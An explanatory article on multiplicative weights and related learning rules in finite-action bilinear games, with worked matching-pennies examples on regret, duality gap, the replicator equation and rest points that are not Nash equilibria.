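# Multiplicative weights and other non-gradient learning rules in finite-action bilinear games

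## What is a finite-action bilinear game, and how do players learn in one?

A finite-action bilinear game is a game between two players, each of whom has a finite list of actions and may choose among them at random. Rock-paper-scissors is an example, and so, in principle, is two-player poker if a complete plan for every possible hand counts as a single action. Mathematicians have known since the 1920s that such games have a solution when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Around 1950, they began to ask whether two players who each follow a simple rule, round after round, will find that solution by themselves. In the best-known such rule, multiplicative weights (MWU), a player keeps a probability for each action and raises it when the action would have done well.

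### The game

Call the two players the row player and the column player. If the row player picks action i and the column player picks action j, the row player receives the number A_ij and the column player receives B_ij. The two payoff matrices A and B describe the whole game. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, written x for the row player and y for the column player. An interior strategy gives every action positive probability, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. The players draw their actions independently, so the pair (i, j) comes up with probability x_i y_j, and the row player's expected payoff is

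x'Ay = Σ_i Σ_j x_i A_ij y_j

where the prime marks a transpose. The column player's expected payoff is x'By.

The payoff x'Ay is called bilinear because it is linear in each player's strategy when the other's is fixed. If the column player's strategy y is fixed, the vector Ay lists the average payoff of each of the row player's actions, and x'Ay is the average of that list weighted by x. Moving one percentage point of probability from one given action to another therefore changes the payoff by the same amount whatever x is. The same argument with x fixed gives linearity in y. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called the payoffs of a game with any number of players "polylinear forms in the probabilities", and bilinear is the two-player case. The payoff is not linear in x and y taken together, a distinction that Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) draw in *From Average-Iterate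 to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*.

Matching pennies is the standard small example. Each player shows a coin, heads or tails. The row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not, and the column player's payoff is the reverse. The row player's matrix A is:

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Row shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Let p be the row player's probability of heads and q the column player's. The row player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). With q fixed at 0.7, this is 0.4(2p − 1), a straight line in p. If the players keep p = q, the payoff is (2p − 1)², a parabola that equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 0 at p = 1/2.

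A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided the players may mix. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2. If q were above 1/2, the row player's only best reply would be to show heads every time, and the column player's only best reply to that would be tails every time, which contradicts q being above 1/2. A similar argument rules out q below 1/2, so q = 1/2, and the same reasoning with the players' roles swapped shows that p = 1/2.

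At this equilibrium, both of the row player's actions have a payoff of 0, so the row player has no incentive to stay at p = 1/2. Moving to p = 0.6 doesn't change the row player's payoff as long as q stays at 0.5, but it lets the column player gain by changing q. The pair p = 0.6, q = 0.5 is the running example from here on.

### Zero-sum and general-sum games

A game is zero-sum if A + B = 0, so that whatever one player wins the other loses, as in matching pennies. In a general-sum game, the two matrices need not satisfy this condition. Suppose both players win 1 when the coins match and both lose 1 when they do not. This coordination game has three equilibria: both always show heads, both always show tails, or both mix evenly. The first two give each player 1 and the third gives each player 0. Nash noted that in a two-person zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same at every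 equilibrium.

The number of equilibria in a game matters a good deal for learning, and the literature is not always careful about it. A two-player, finite-action bilinear game can have more than one Nash equilibrium, as the coordination game does. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), which studies players who follow the gradients of their own costs, nevertheless says that the structure of these games guarantees a unique Nash equilibrium and no other critical points, meaning points where the gradient rule stops moving. Matching pennies does fit this description.

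Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, point out that a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium with probability one if the entries of its payoff matrix A are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. But the games people study are not usually drawn at random. For example, if the row player in matching pennies has a second, identical way of showing heads, there are infinitely many equilibria, because the row player can split the probability of heads between the two in any proportion.

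The central fact about zero-sum games is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain it by asking what happens if one player has to commit first. With pure strategies, going first in matching pennies is hopeless, since the second player sees the coin and wins every time. Now let the first player announce a mixed strategy instead, while the coin itself stays hidden. A row player who announces p = 0.6 faces a column player who always shows tails, and loses 0.2 a round on average. A row player who announces p = 0.5 loses nothing. The theorem states that with mixed strategies the order never matters:

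max_x min_y x'Ay = min_y max_x x'Ay = v

The number v is the value of the game, which is 0 for matching pennies. A pair (x, y) is an equilibrium of a zero-sum game exactly when x attains the maximum on the left and y attains the minimum on the right.

The theorem also supplies a measure of how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. The duality gap is the total amount the two players could gain by best-responding, each to the other's current strategy. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, write it as

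Gap(x, y) = max_i (Ay)_i − min_j (A'x)_j

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. At p = 0.6, q = 0.5, heads and tails both earn the row player 0, so the first term is 0. The row player's strategy earns 0.2 against heads and −0.2 against tails, so the second term is −0.2. The gap is therefore 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2, all of which the column player could gain by switching to tails. For any p and q in matching pennies, the gap is |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|, which is at most 2. In general-sum games, Cai and colleagues use the same idea, called the total gap, which is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

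### Why learn, when one can solve?

A zero-sum game can also be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) explains how. The row player looks for the largest number u such that some mixed strategy earns at least u against every column. In matching pennies, if the row player plays heads with probability p, the constraints are 2p − 1 ≥ u and 1 − 2p ≥ u. Adding them gives u ≤ 0, and p = 1/2 attains u = 0. Converting an arbitrary linear program into a game is harder than textbooks suggest. George Dantzig's 1951 proof left out certain cases, which Ilan Adler covered only in 2013.

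Standard software quickly solves the linear program for a small game, but Freund and Schapire gave three reasons to use a learning rule instead. The player may not know the matrix, the matrix may be too large for linear programming, or the opponent may not be playing to win, in which case a player who adapts can earn more than the value of the game.

Size has probably mattered most of the three in practice. Nguyen and colleagues trace a line of game-playing programs built on regret matching, a relative of MWU. Cepheus came close to solving a two-player form of limit poker, and Libratus beat top professionals at the no-limit form. These programs split the game into its separate decision points and run a small learner at each, which avoids writing down one gigantic matrix. The equilibrium solver in Obscuro belongs to the same family. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information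 games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro as the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board.

Iterative methods for games can also solve linear programs. The method in *PDLP* (2025) applies a gradient-type rule to the minimax form of a linear program. It solved eight of eleven test problems, which had between 125 million and 6.3 billion nonzero entries, to within 1% in six days on one machine.

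The third use is training AI systems against each other. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language-model policies compete to produce the response that a model of human preferences favours. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, the two players' chances of being preferred always sum to one, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. The actions are all possible responses, a finite but astronomically long list. Other training schemes fall outside the zero-sum theory. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacker model and a defender model together, a game that is zero-sum only if their rewards are exact opposites.

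### The learning loop

Nearly all of the theory assumes the same repeated procedure. In each round t:

1. The row player chooses a mixed strategy x_t and the column player chooses y_t, neither seeing the other's choice.
2. Each player observes what every one of their own actions would have earned: the row player sees the vector Ay_t and the column player sees B'x_t.
3. Each player updates their strategy by some fixed rule.

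Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs, or even that there is another player. In step 2, though, the players see the expected payoffs of all their actions against the opponent's whole mixed strategy, including actions they did not take. Cai and colleagues call this gradient feedback, because Ay is the gradient of x'Ay with respect to x. They contrast it with the harder bandit case, in which a player learns only the payoff they received. Timing also varies, and the poker programs typically update one player at a time, so that the second player responds to the first player's new strategy.

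In the running example, the row player sees (0, 0) in the first round and has no reason to move. The column player sees −0.2 for heads and +0.2 for tails, and shifts towards tails. The size of the shift depends on the step size, usually written η, which sets how strongly a difference in payoffs changes the probabilities. Under MWU, a step size of 0.1 takes q from 0.50 to 0.49, and a step size of 1 takes it to about 0.40. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on MWU as multiplying η by ten, so the units of payoff matter. The players need not share a step size. Hadiji and Sachs (2026) give each player a separate one in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*.

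### Measuring progress

Regret measures how well a player has done over time. It is how much more the player would have earned with the best single fixed action in hindsight. For the row player after T rounds it is

Reg(T) = max_i Σ_t (Ay_t)_i − Σ_t x_t'Ay_t

In the first round of the example, the column player earns 0 but would have earned 0.2 by always showing tails, so the column player's regret is 0.2. The row player's regret is 0. If neither player changed strategy for ten rounds, the column player's regret would grow to 2. A rule is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round goes to zero. The comparison holds the opponent's past strategies fixed, even though an opponent who faced tails every time would have played differently.

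Players can have low regret even while their strategies keep changing. The table shows four rounds of matching pennies, with strategies picked by hand to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Round | p | q | Gap this round | Average p so far | Average q so far | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
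| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The strategies circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. After four rounds both players have zero regret, and the average play (the mean of all strategies used so far) is exactly p = q = 1/2. The last iterate (the current strategy pair) still has a gap of 0.2. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) stresses that convergent, cycling and even chaotic play can all have equally low regret, so regret cannot be used to distinguish them.

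Whether the average or the last iterate matters depends on the purpose. A running average is enough for computing an equilibrium, but predicting what the players will actually do requires the last iterate. Nguyen and colleagues also track the best iterate, the round with the smallest gap so far. They note that in games with many equilibria, the last iterate's gap can shrink to zero while the strategies keep drifting along the set of equilibria without settling on one.

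The remaining measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the equilibrium (x*, y*) to the current strategies:

KL = Σ_i x*_i ln(x*_i / x_i) + Σ_j y*_j ln(y*_j / y_j)

At p = 0.6, q = 0.5, the column player's part is zero, and the total KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020. With q still at 0.5, moving p to 0.99 gives a gap of 0.98 and a KL divergence of about 1.6. Moving p to 0.999999 raises the gap only to just under 1, but it raises the KL divergence to about 6.2. The KL divergence grows without limit as the probability of any action the equilibrium uses approaches zero.

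Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, prove that in a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium the two measures obey

Gap² ≤ (2a)² · KL

where a is the largest absolute entry of A. In the example this reads 0.04 ≤ 0.08. A small KL divergence therefore forces a small gap, but a small gap can go with a large KL divergence. Multiply every payoff in matching pennies by 0.001, and the gap at p = 0.999999 falls from about 1 to about 0.001 while the KL divergence stays at 6.2.

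## How does multiplicative weights work, and how far is it from a gradient method?

After each round, a player who uses multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential of that action's payoff, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one again. Write u_t for the payoff vector the player sees in round t, which is Ay_t for the row player and B'x_t for the column player. With step size η, the row player's rule is

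x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} exp(η u_{t,i}) / Σ_j x_{t,j} exp(η u_{t,j})

and the column player's rule has the same form. Both players update at the same moment.

### Two rounds of matching pennies

The players start at p = 0.6, q = 0.5 with η = 0.1. In the first round, as before, the row player stays at p = 0.6, and the column player's payoffs are −0.2 for heads and +0.2 for tails. The column player's weight on heads goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × e^(−0.02) ≈ 0.4901, and the weight on tails goes to 0.5 × e^(0.02) ≈ 0.5101. Dividing the heads weight by their sum, 1.0002, gives q = 0.490.

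In the second round, the column player shows tails slightly more often, so heads earns the row player −0.02 and tails earns +0.02. The row player's weights become 0.6 × 0.998 ≈ 0.5988 and 0.4 × 1.002 ≈ 0.4008, which gives p = 0.599. The column player still faces p = 0.6, so it applies the same multipliers as in the first round, which gives q = 0.480.

The odds are easier to follow than the probabilities because the division by the sum cancels. Each round, MWU multiplies the odds of heads, p/(1 − p), by exp(η × (payoff of heads − payoff of tails)). The column player's odds start at 1 and shrink by a factor of e^(−0.04) in each of the two rounds.

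### The strategy as a softmax of past payoffs

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so any number of rounds collapses into a single formula. Let U_i be the total that action i would have earned so far. Then the current probability of action i is proportional to

x_{1,i} exp(η U_i)

If the player started from the uniform strategy, the starting probabilities cancel and the current strategy is the softmax of ηU, the exponentials of its entries divided by their sum. After two rounds of the example, the column player's totals are −0.4 for heads and +0.4 for tails, so q = e^(−0.04) / (e^(−0.04) + e^(0.04)) = 0.480, as before. The row player started with probability 0.6 on heads rather than 0.5, which is equivalent to adding ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 to the exponent for heads. At η = 0.1, the total payoff for tails must exceed the total for heads by about 4 to cancel this.

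Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, writes the same softmax with each action's summed regret in place of its summed payoff. The two versions are equal because the summed regrets and payoffs differ by the same number for every action, which cancels in the softmax. Economists call this map logit choice, which Mertikopoulos and colleagues trace to Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose among discrete options.

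The formula also implies that MWU can make a positive probability extremely small but never exactly zero, and that it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

Researchers in several fields arrived at the rule separately. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth studied a forecaster who consults many experts and reduces the weight of each one who predicts wrongly, and Volodimir Vovk developed a similar method. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, adapted Littlestone and Warmuth's rule to a wider class of decision problems under the name Hedge. Their version for matrix games multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of the action's loss, which is the rule above with β = e^(−η). Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, replace Hedge's exponential factor with a linear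 one, 1 − η × cost, which is nearly the same for small η.

### One problem, two penalties

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from a simple trade-off. Suppose the player wants a new strategy x' that would have done well in the round just finished, but doesn't want to stray far from the current strategy x. The player can then choose x' to maximise

u·x' − (1/η) KL(x' ‖ x), with KL(x' ‖ x) = Σ_i x'_i ln(x'_i / x_i)

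This is the KL formula from before, with the new strategy in the place of the equilibrium. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each x'_i must equal one common constant λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

u_i − (1/η)(ln(x'_i / x_i) + 1) = λ

Solving for x'_i gives x_i exp(ηu_i) times a factor that is the same for every action. The probabilities must add up to one, which determines this factor, so x' is exactly the MWU update for any η.

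Now replace the KL penalty with a squared distance, and maximise

u·x' − (1/(2η)) Σ_i (x'_i − x_i)²

Completing the square shows that the best x' is the valid strategy closest to x + ηu. Since u is the gradient of the player's payoff, this is gradient play. (Farina's definition omits the ½ from the penalty, which would halve the step, but the projection formula beside it is the usual one.) In the first round of the example, the column player moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.48, 0.52), so q falls to 0.48, compared with 0.49 under MWU. The two rules use the same payoff vector and objective, and differ only in how they measure the distance the player has moved.

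Both are cases of online mirror descent, in which the penalty is the gap between h(x') and the straight-line extrapolation of h from x, for any suitable convex function h. Taking h to be the negative entropy, Σ x_i ln x_i, gives the KL penalty, and taking half the sum of squares gives the squared distance. A related method, follow the regularised leader, works from the totals instead and chooses the x' that maximises U·x' − h(x')/η. It is named after follow the leader, which puts all the probability on whichever action has the highest total so far.

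Farina gives a sequence of payoffs that shows why follow-the-leader needs regularising. Two actions pay (0, ½) in the first round, and then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A player who follows the leader, and breaks the opening tie in favour of the first action, always picks the action that pays 0 that round, while either fixed action earns about half a point a round. MWU with η = 0.1 stays close to an even mix and earns about 0.49 a round.

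With the entropy, mirror descent and follow the regularised leader both give MWU. With the squared distance, they can differ once an action's probability hits zero. Suppose q starts at 0.5 and the payoffs push it down by 0.3 twice and then up by 0.3. Gradient play (mirror descent with the squared distance) stops at zero in the second round and discards the remaining 0.1, so it ends at 0.3. Follow the regularised leader sums all three changes and ends at 0.2.

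### Small steps and the replicator equation

When η is small, exp(ηu_i) is close to 1 + ηu_i, and the sum in the denominator is close to 1 + ηū, where ū = Σ_j x_j u_j is the player's average payoff. The change in x_i over one round is then about η x_i (u_i − ū). Dividing by η and letting it shrink to zero gives the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū)

In the replicator equation, an action's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. One round of MWU corresponds to η units of time. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 as a model of biological evolution, where x_i is the share of a population that carries trait i and u_i is that trait's reproductive fitness.

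For matching pennies, the equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the rates of change are 0 for p and −0.1 for q. Over 0.1 units of time, q falls to about 0.49, in line with the exact MWU step.

The factor p(1 − p) is the main practical difference from gradient play. It equals 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The table shows one round with η = 0.1 for a player who currently earns 0.4 less from heads than from tails.

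| Current probability of heads | Change under MWU | Change under gradient play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.010 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.0037 | −0.02 |
| 0.99 | −0.00040 | −0.02 |
| 0.999 | −0.000041 | −0.02 |

Suppose a player puts probability 0.999 on one action, and the other action earns more by the same amount every round. MWU needs about 173 rounds to return to an even mix, while gradient play needs 25. Starting from 0.999999, MWU needs about 345 rounds, and gradient play still needs 25. If heads has a probability of 0.01 and earns 0.4 less than tails, gradient play drops that probability to zero in one round, whereas MWU only lowers it to 0.0096.

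Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in two groups of algorithms that researchers had mostly analysed separately. One group performs gradient ascent on known payoffs, and the other learns from the rewards of the actions it tries. In two-action games, the equations of motion for both groups contain the same payoff difference. Plain gradient ascent multiplies this difference by a constant, and Cross learning, the simplest of the reinforcement learners, multiplies it by the same constant and by p(1 − p). With more actions, gradient ascent compares each action's payoff with the unweighted average of all payoffs. The replicator equation uses an average weighted by the current probabilities, and then scales each action's change by its own probability.

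The small-step limit loses information. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, by Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, compares three discrete-time rules that all approach the replicator equation as the step size shrinks: competition between genotypes, imitation of more successful neighbours, and exponential weights (MWU). It tests them on a congestion game with two options, each of which gets worse as more of the population picks it. The replicator equation always converges in this game, and so does the genotype model at any step size. Imitation can converge or become chaotic, depending on the equilibrium and the step size. Exponential weights becomes chaotic in nearly every case once the step size passes a threshold. So the replicator equation is a reliable guide to MWU over a limited time with small steps, but a much weaker guide to its long-run behaviour.

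### Is it a gradient method?

The factor p(1 − p) has a geometric meaning. For a small change Δp, the KL penalty is approximately

(Δp)² / (2p(1 − p))

The penalty for a move of 0.001 is therefore about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5, whereas under squared distance it is the same at every p. This makes some sense for probabilities. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 makes tails ten times rarer, while the same-sized move from 0.5 to 0.509 hardly changes how the player behaves. Maximising the payoff gain minus this approximate penalty gives Δp = η p(1 − p)(u_1 − u_2), where u_1 and u_2 are the payoffs of heads and tails, which is one small step of the replicator equation. A gradient step that measures distance in this way is called a natural gradient step.

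MWU matches natural gradient ascent exactly, for any step size η, if the player works with the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of the payoff with respect to z is p(1 − p)(u_1 − u_2). The natural gradient divides this by the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution responds to its parameter and here equals p(1 − p). This leaves u_1 − u_2, and adding η(u_1 − u_2) to z is the MWU rule for the odds.

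Leaving out the division gives a different rule, the softmax policy gradient common in reinforcement learning. It slows down even more near the edges, because the factor p(1 − p) enters twice, in the derivative and in converting z back to p. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares hedging with softmax policy gradients in settings where several agents learn at once.

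The payoff vector that MWU uses is the gradient, and its update is a gradient step under a non-Euclidean measure of distance. MWU is "non-gradient" only in the narrow sense that it doesn't follow the ordinary Euclidean gradient in either the probabilities or the log-odds.

Eric Mazumdar, Lillian Ratliff and Shankar Sastry count MWU among "other gradient-like algorithms" in the introduction to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, but call it "non gradient-based" in their discussion of earlier work. They also cite its cycles as an example of behavior observed in gradient-based learning. Their table of gradient learning rules includes an "experts" rule, which adds each action's expected payoff to that action's parameter. If those parameters are softmax scores, the rule is MWU.

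The wording matters because the theorems cover players who follow the plain derivative of their own cost, scaled only by a step size. Under MWU, the extra factor goes to zero at the pure strategies, so the probabilities can stay fixed where the gradient is not zero. The critical points of gradient play therefore don't determine where MWU can come to rest.

Some rules in this field have a better claim than MWU to the label "non-gradient". In fictitious play, each player plays a best reply to the opponent's average past play. Arora and colleagues describe MWU as a soft version of this rule, and the softmax turns into fictitious play as η goes to infinity. Regret matching sets each action's probability in proportion to its summed regret, counting negative sums as zero. Both rules use the same payoff vector as MWU, so they also use gradient feedback, but as usually written, neither has a step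 size or a penalty for moving.

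## Can learning stop at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium?

Gradient play can settle at a point that one of the players would rather leave, but only if payoffs curve in a way that finite-action games do not allow. Eric Mazumdar, Lillian Ratliff and Shankar Sastry constructed games of this kind in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, where a strategy can be any real number. They set finite-action bilinear games aside because, as mentioned earlier, they claim that these games have a unique Nash equilibrium and no other critical points, so learning cannot stop anywhere else. That conclusion is correct for gradient play, but the uniqueness claim is false for many games, and multiplicative weights, which the same passage mentions, has rest points that are not equilibria.

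### A rest point that one player would leave

Their zero-sum example is quadratic. Player 1 chooses x1 to minimise f and player 2 chooses x2 to maximise it, where

f(x1, x2) = (a/2)x1² + b·x1x2 + (c/2)x2²

Take a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1. Gradient play with step size η is then

x1 ← x1 − η(2x1 + 2x2)
x2 ← x2 + η(2x1 + x2)

Both gradients are zero only at the origin. If player 1 stays at 0, player 2 earns x2²/2, which is positive for every x2 except 0, so the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. Any equilibrium of this game would need zero gradients, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

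Gradient play converges to the origin anyway. For small steps, convergence depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix of coefficients that the players move against, which has rows (2, 2) and (−2, −1). The eigenvalues are 1/2 ± 1.32i. The positive real part makes the strategies approach the origin, and the imaginary part makes them spiral. At η = 0.1, the distance to the origin shrinks by about 4% a round over the long run.

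The attraction comes from player 1's reaction. Suppose player 2 has drifted to x2 = 1. Player 1's best reply is x1 = −1, and against that reply player 2's gradient is −2 + 1 = −1, which points back towards 0. Player 2 would do better to leave 0 if player 1 stood still, but player 1 moves too. Mazumdar and his co-authors show that the same thing happens whenever a > c > 0 and b² > ac.

Setting a = c = 0 removes the curvature and leaves the bilinear game f = 2x1x2. The origin is now an equilibrium, because player 2 earns 0 against x1 = 0 whatever x2 is. But gradient play no longer converges to it, because the eigenvalues become ±2i, with no real part, and under very small steps the strategies circle the origin forever.

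The same paper also proves that gradient play in a zero-sum game converges to an equilibrium from nearby starting points if, at that equilibrium, each player's cost curves strictly upwards in that player's own strategy. Nearly all smooth games satisfy this condition at their equilibria, but a bilinear payoff has no such curvature, so the theorem does not cover matching pennies.

### Why linear payoffs rule this out

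The correct part of the claim goes back to a lemma in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000; posted 2013). The paper proves that in games with two players and two actions each, if gradient play with very small steps converges to a point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

Their argument uses only linearity. Suppose play has stopped, but the column player could still gain by switching to another strategy. The column player's payoff is linear in their own strategy, so going a hundredth of the way to the better strategy brings a hundredth of the gain. The gradient therefore has a positive component toward the better strategy, and gradient play would have moved. In the quadratic game above, player 2 gains a half by going from x2 = 0 to x2 = 1, but going a hundredth of the way gains only 0.00005, a ten-thousandth as much, because player 2's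 gradient at 0 is zero.

The argument extends to any number of actions. Write u for the row player's payoff vector. A step of gradient play moves x to the valid strategy closest to x + ηu, and by the geometry of projections x is already the closest exactly when

u·x' ≤ u·x for every valid strategy x'

Here u·x' is the payoff of x' against the opponent's current strategy, so the condition means that x is a best reply. It holds for both players if and only if the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The rest points of projected gradient play are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria, for every step size, in general-sum games too.

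### How many equilibria are there?

In a two-by-two game, let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose their first action. The row player's payoff changes with p at the rate

(A11 + A22 − A12 − A21)q − (A22 − A12)

If the bracket is not zero, exactly one value of q makes this rate zero. The same goes for the column player's payoff and p. Singh and colleagues call the point where both rates are zero the centre:

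p* = (B22 − B21) / (B11 + B22 − B12 − B21)
q* = (A22 − A12) / (A11 + A22 − A12 − A21)

Each player's coordinate depends only on the other player's payoffs. For matching pennies, the formulas give p* = −2/−4 = 1/2 and q* = 2/4 = 1/2, so the equilibrium is at the centre, as Mazumdar et al. describe.

The coordination game from earlier also has one centre, at p = q = 1/2, but it has three equilibria. When both players show heads, the row player's payoff still rises with p at the rate 2, and gradient play stops only because p cannot exceed 1. So "no other critical points" is true of this game if a critical point must have zero gradient, but false if every point where projected gradient play stops counts as one.

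In the prisoner's dilemma, the centre lies outside the range of valid probabilities. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If p and q are the probabilities that the row and column players cooperate, the row player's payoff changes with p at the rate −q − 1, which is zero at q = −1. The game is symmetric, so the centre, where both players' rates are zero, is (−1, −1). The rate is negative at every valid q, so both players move to p = q = 0, the only equilibrium. If the lone defector earns 4 instead of 5, the coefficient of q is zero, so the rate is −1 everywhere and there is no centre.

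To see how common these cases are, suppose the eight payoffs of a two-by-two game are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The centre is a valid pair of strategies only if each player's better action depends on what the other player does. This holds for each player with probability 1/2, so it holds for both in a quarter of games. Half of those games resemble matching pennies, where the centre is the only equilibrium, and half resemble the coordination game, which has three equilibria. In the other three quarters of games, the only equilibrium is a corner, where both players use pure strategies. So only one game in eight has a unique equilibrium that is also the only zero of the gradient.

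Neither games with several equilibria nor games with only one are rare exceptions, because both properties can survive small changes to the payoffs. In the coordination game, a player who leaves either pure equilibrium loses 2, so both equilibria survive if every payoff changes by less than 1. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) reports that a two-player game with a unique equilibrium still has a unique equilibrium after any small enough change.

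### Zero-sum games come closer

In a zero-sum game, every point on the straight line between two equilibria is also an equilibrium, so the game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many. Other games can have points between equilibria that are not equilibria themselves, such as p = q = 1/4 in the coordination game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) uses the zero-sum property in a short argument for uniqueness. Robert Wilson showed in 1971 that almost all games have a finite, odd number of equilibria, and a zero-sum game with finitely many must have exactly one.

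The result is older than that argument. In 1945, Irving Kaplansky studied games in which every optimal strategy of both players uses every action. In such a game, neither player can have two optimal strategies, since the line through them would stay optimal until it reached the edge, where some action has probability zero. Shapley, Karlin and Bohnenblust (1949), in *Solutions of Discrete, Two-Person Games*, studied the structure of the whole solution set, which mathematicians already knew to be a convex polyhedron. The published version, *Solutions of discrete, two-person games* (1950), proves that the games with a unique solution form an open and everywhere dense set. Such a set can still leave out a set of positive measure. Daskalakis and Panageas use the stronger statement that the exceptions have measure zero, which *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) traces to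 Eric van Damme's work of 1991.

That 2026 paper also shows how to construct exceptions by taking a game with value v and adding a column that pays the row player v' < v whatever the row player does. In matching pennies with v' = −0.2, the new column guarantees the column player 0.2, and the column player always chooses it. The row player then only has to make sure that neither original column pays the column player more than 0.2, which holds for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. So p = 0.6 from the running example, which is not an equilibrium strategy in plain matching pennies, is part of an equilibrium in this game.

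A small payoff change can break the tie. If the safe column pays the row player −0.2 for heads and −0.19 for tails, the row player prefers to play tails as often as is safe, and the only optimal p is about 0.403. Even so, ties are common in designed games. In a sequential game such as poker, some complete plans differ only at decisions that the plans themselves rule out, so they always earn the same payoff. Convergence theorems that assume a unique equilibrium therefore exclude many games of practical interest. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still relies on this assumption to show that, under small payoff changes, the same actions stay in use and the equilibrium moves continuously.

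Equilibria are less often unique in network games, where each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) allows any real vector as a strategy, so the equilibria are the solutions of a system of linear equations. The solution is unique exactly when the system's matrix M is invertible. If every pairwise game is zero-sum, M equals minus its own transpose. If M also has an odd number of rows, its determinant equals minus itself and is therefore zero, so the game cannot have a unique equilibrium.

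Probabilities have limits, but the same algebra applies to interior equilibria. Suppose three players each show a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't, player 2 plays the same game against player 3, and player 3 plays it against player 1. Each player has one free probability, so the total dimension is three. If all three show heads with the same probability, for any probability, nobody can gain by changing alone. Bailey shows that under gradient learning the strategies circle the equilibrium closest to the start. The players' adjustments always add up to zero, so from starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, that equilibrium has all three showing heads with probability 0.533.

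Bailey finds that when strategies are unbounded, almost every two-player game has a unique equilibrium if both players have the same number of free dimensions, and no game does if the numbers differ. The most charitable reading of the claim by Mazumdar et al. is probably that it concerns bilinear payoffs in this unbounded setting, with matching dimensions. Probabilities are bounded, so this reading does not cover them.

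### The rest points of multiplicative weights

Under MWU, a strategy does not change when all the actions it uses earn the same payoff, because they then get the same multiplier. An unused action can earn any amount, since its probability stays at zero. Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to "Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics"*, calls such a point a restricted equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the game without the unused actions. He proves that these are exactly the rest points of a family of rules in which players copy one another, which includes the replicator equation.

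In matching pennies, MWU has five rest points, the centre and the four corners, and only the centre is an equilibrium. The corners are rest points because MWU never gives probability to an action that has none. At the corner where both players show heads, the column player loses 1 every round and could win 1 by switching to tails, and the duality gap is at its maximum of 2. MWU stays at this corner, while gradient play with η = 0.1 moves q, the column player's probability of heads, from 1 to 0.9.

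| Game | Nash equilibria | Valid pairs with zero gradient | Rest points of projected gradient play | Rest points of MWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
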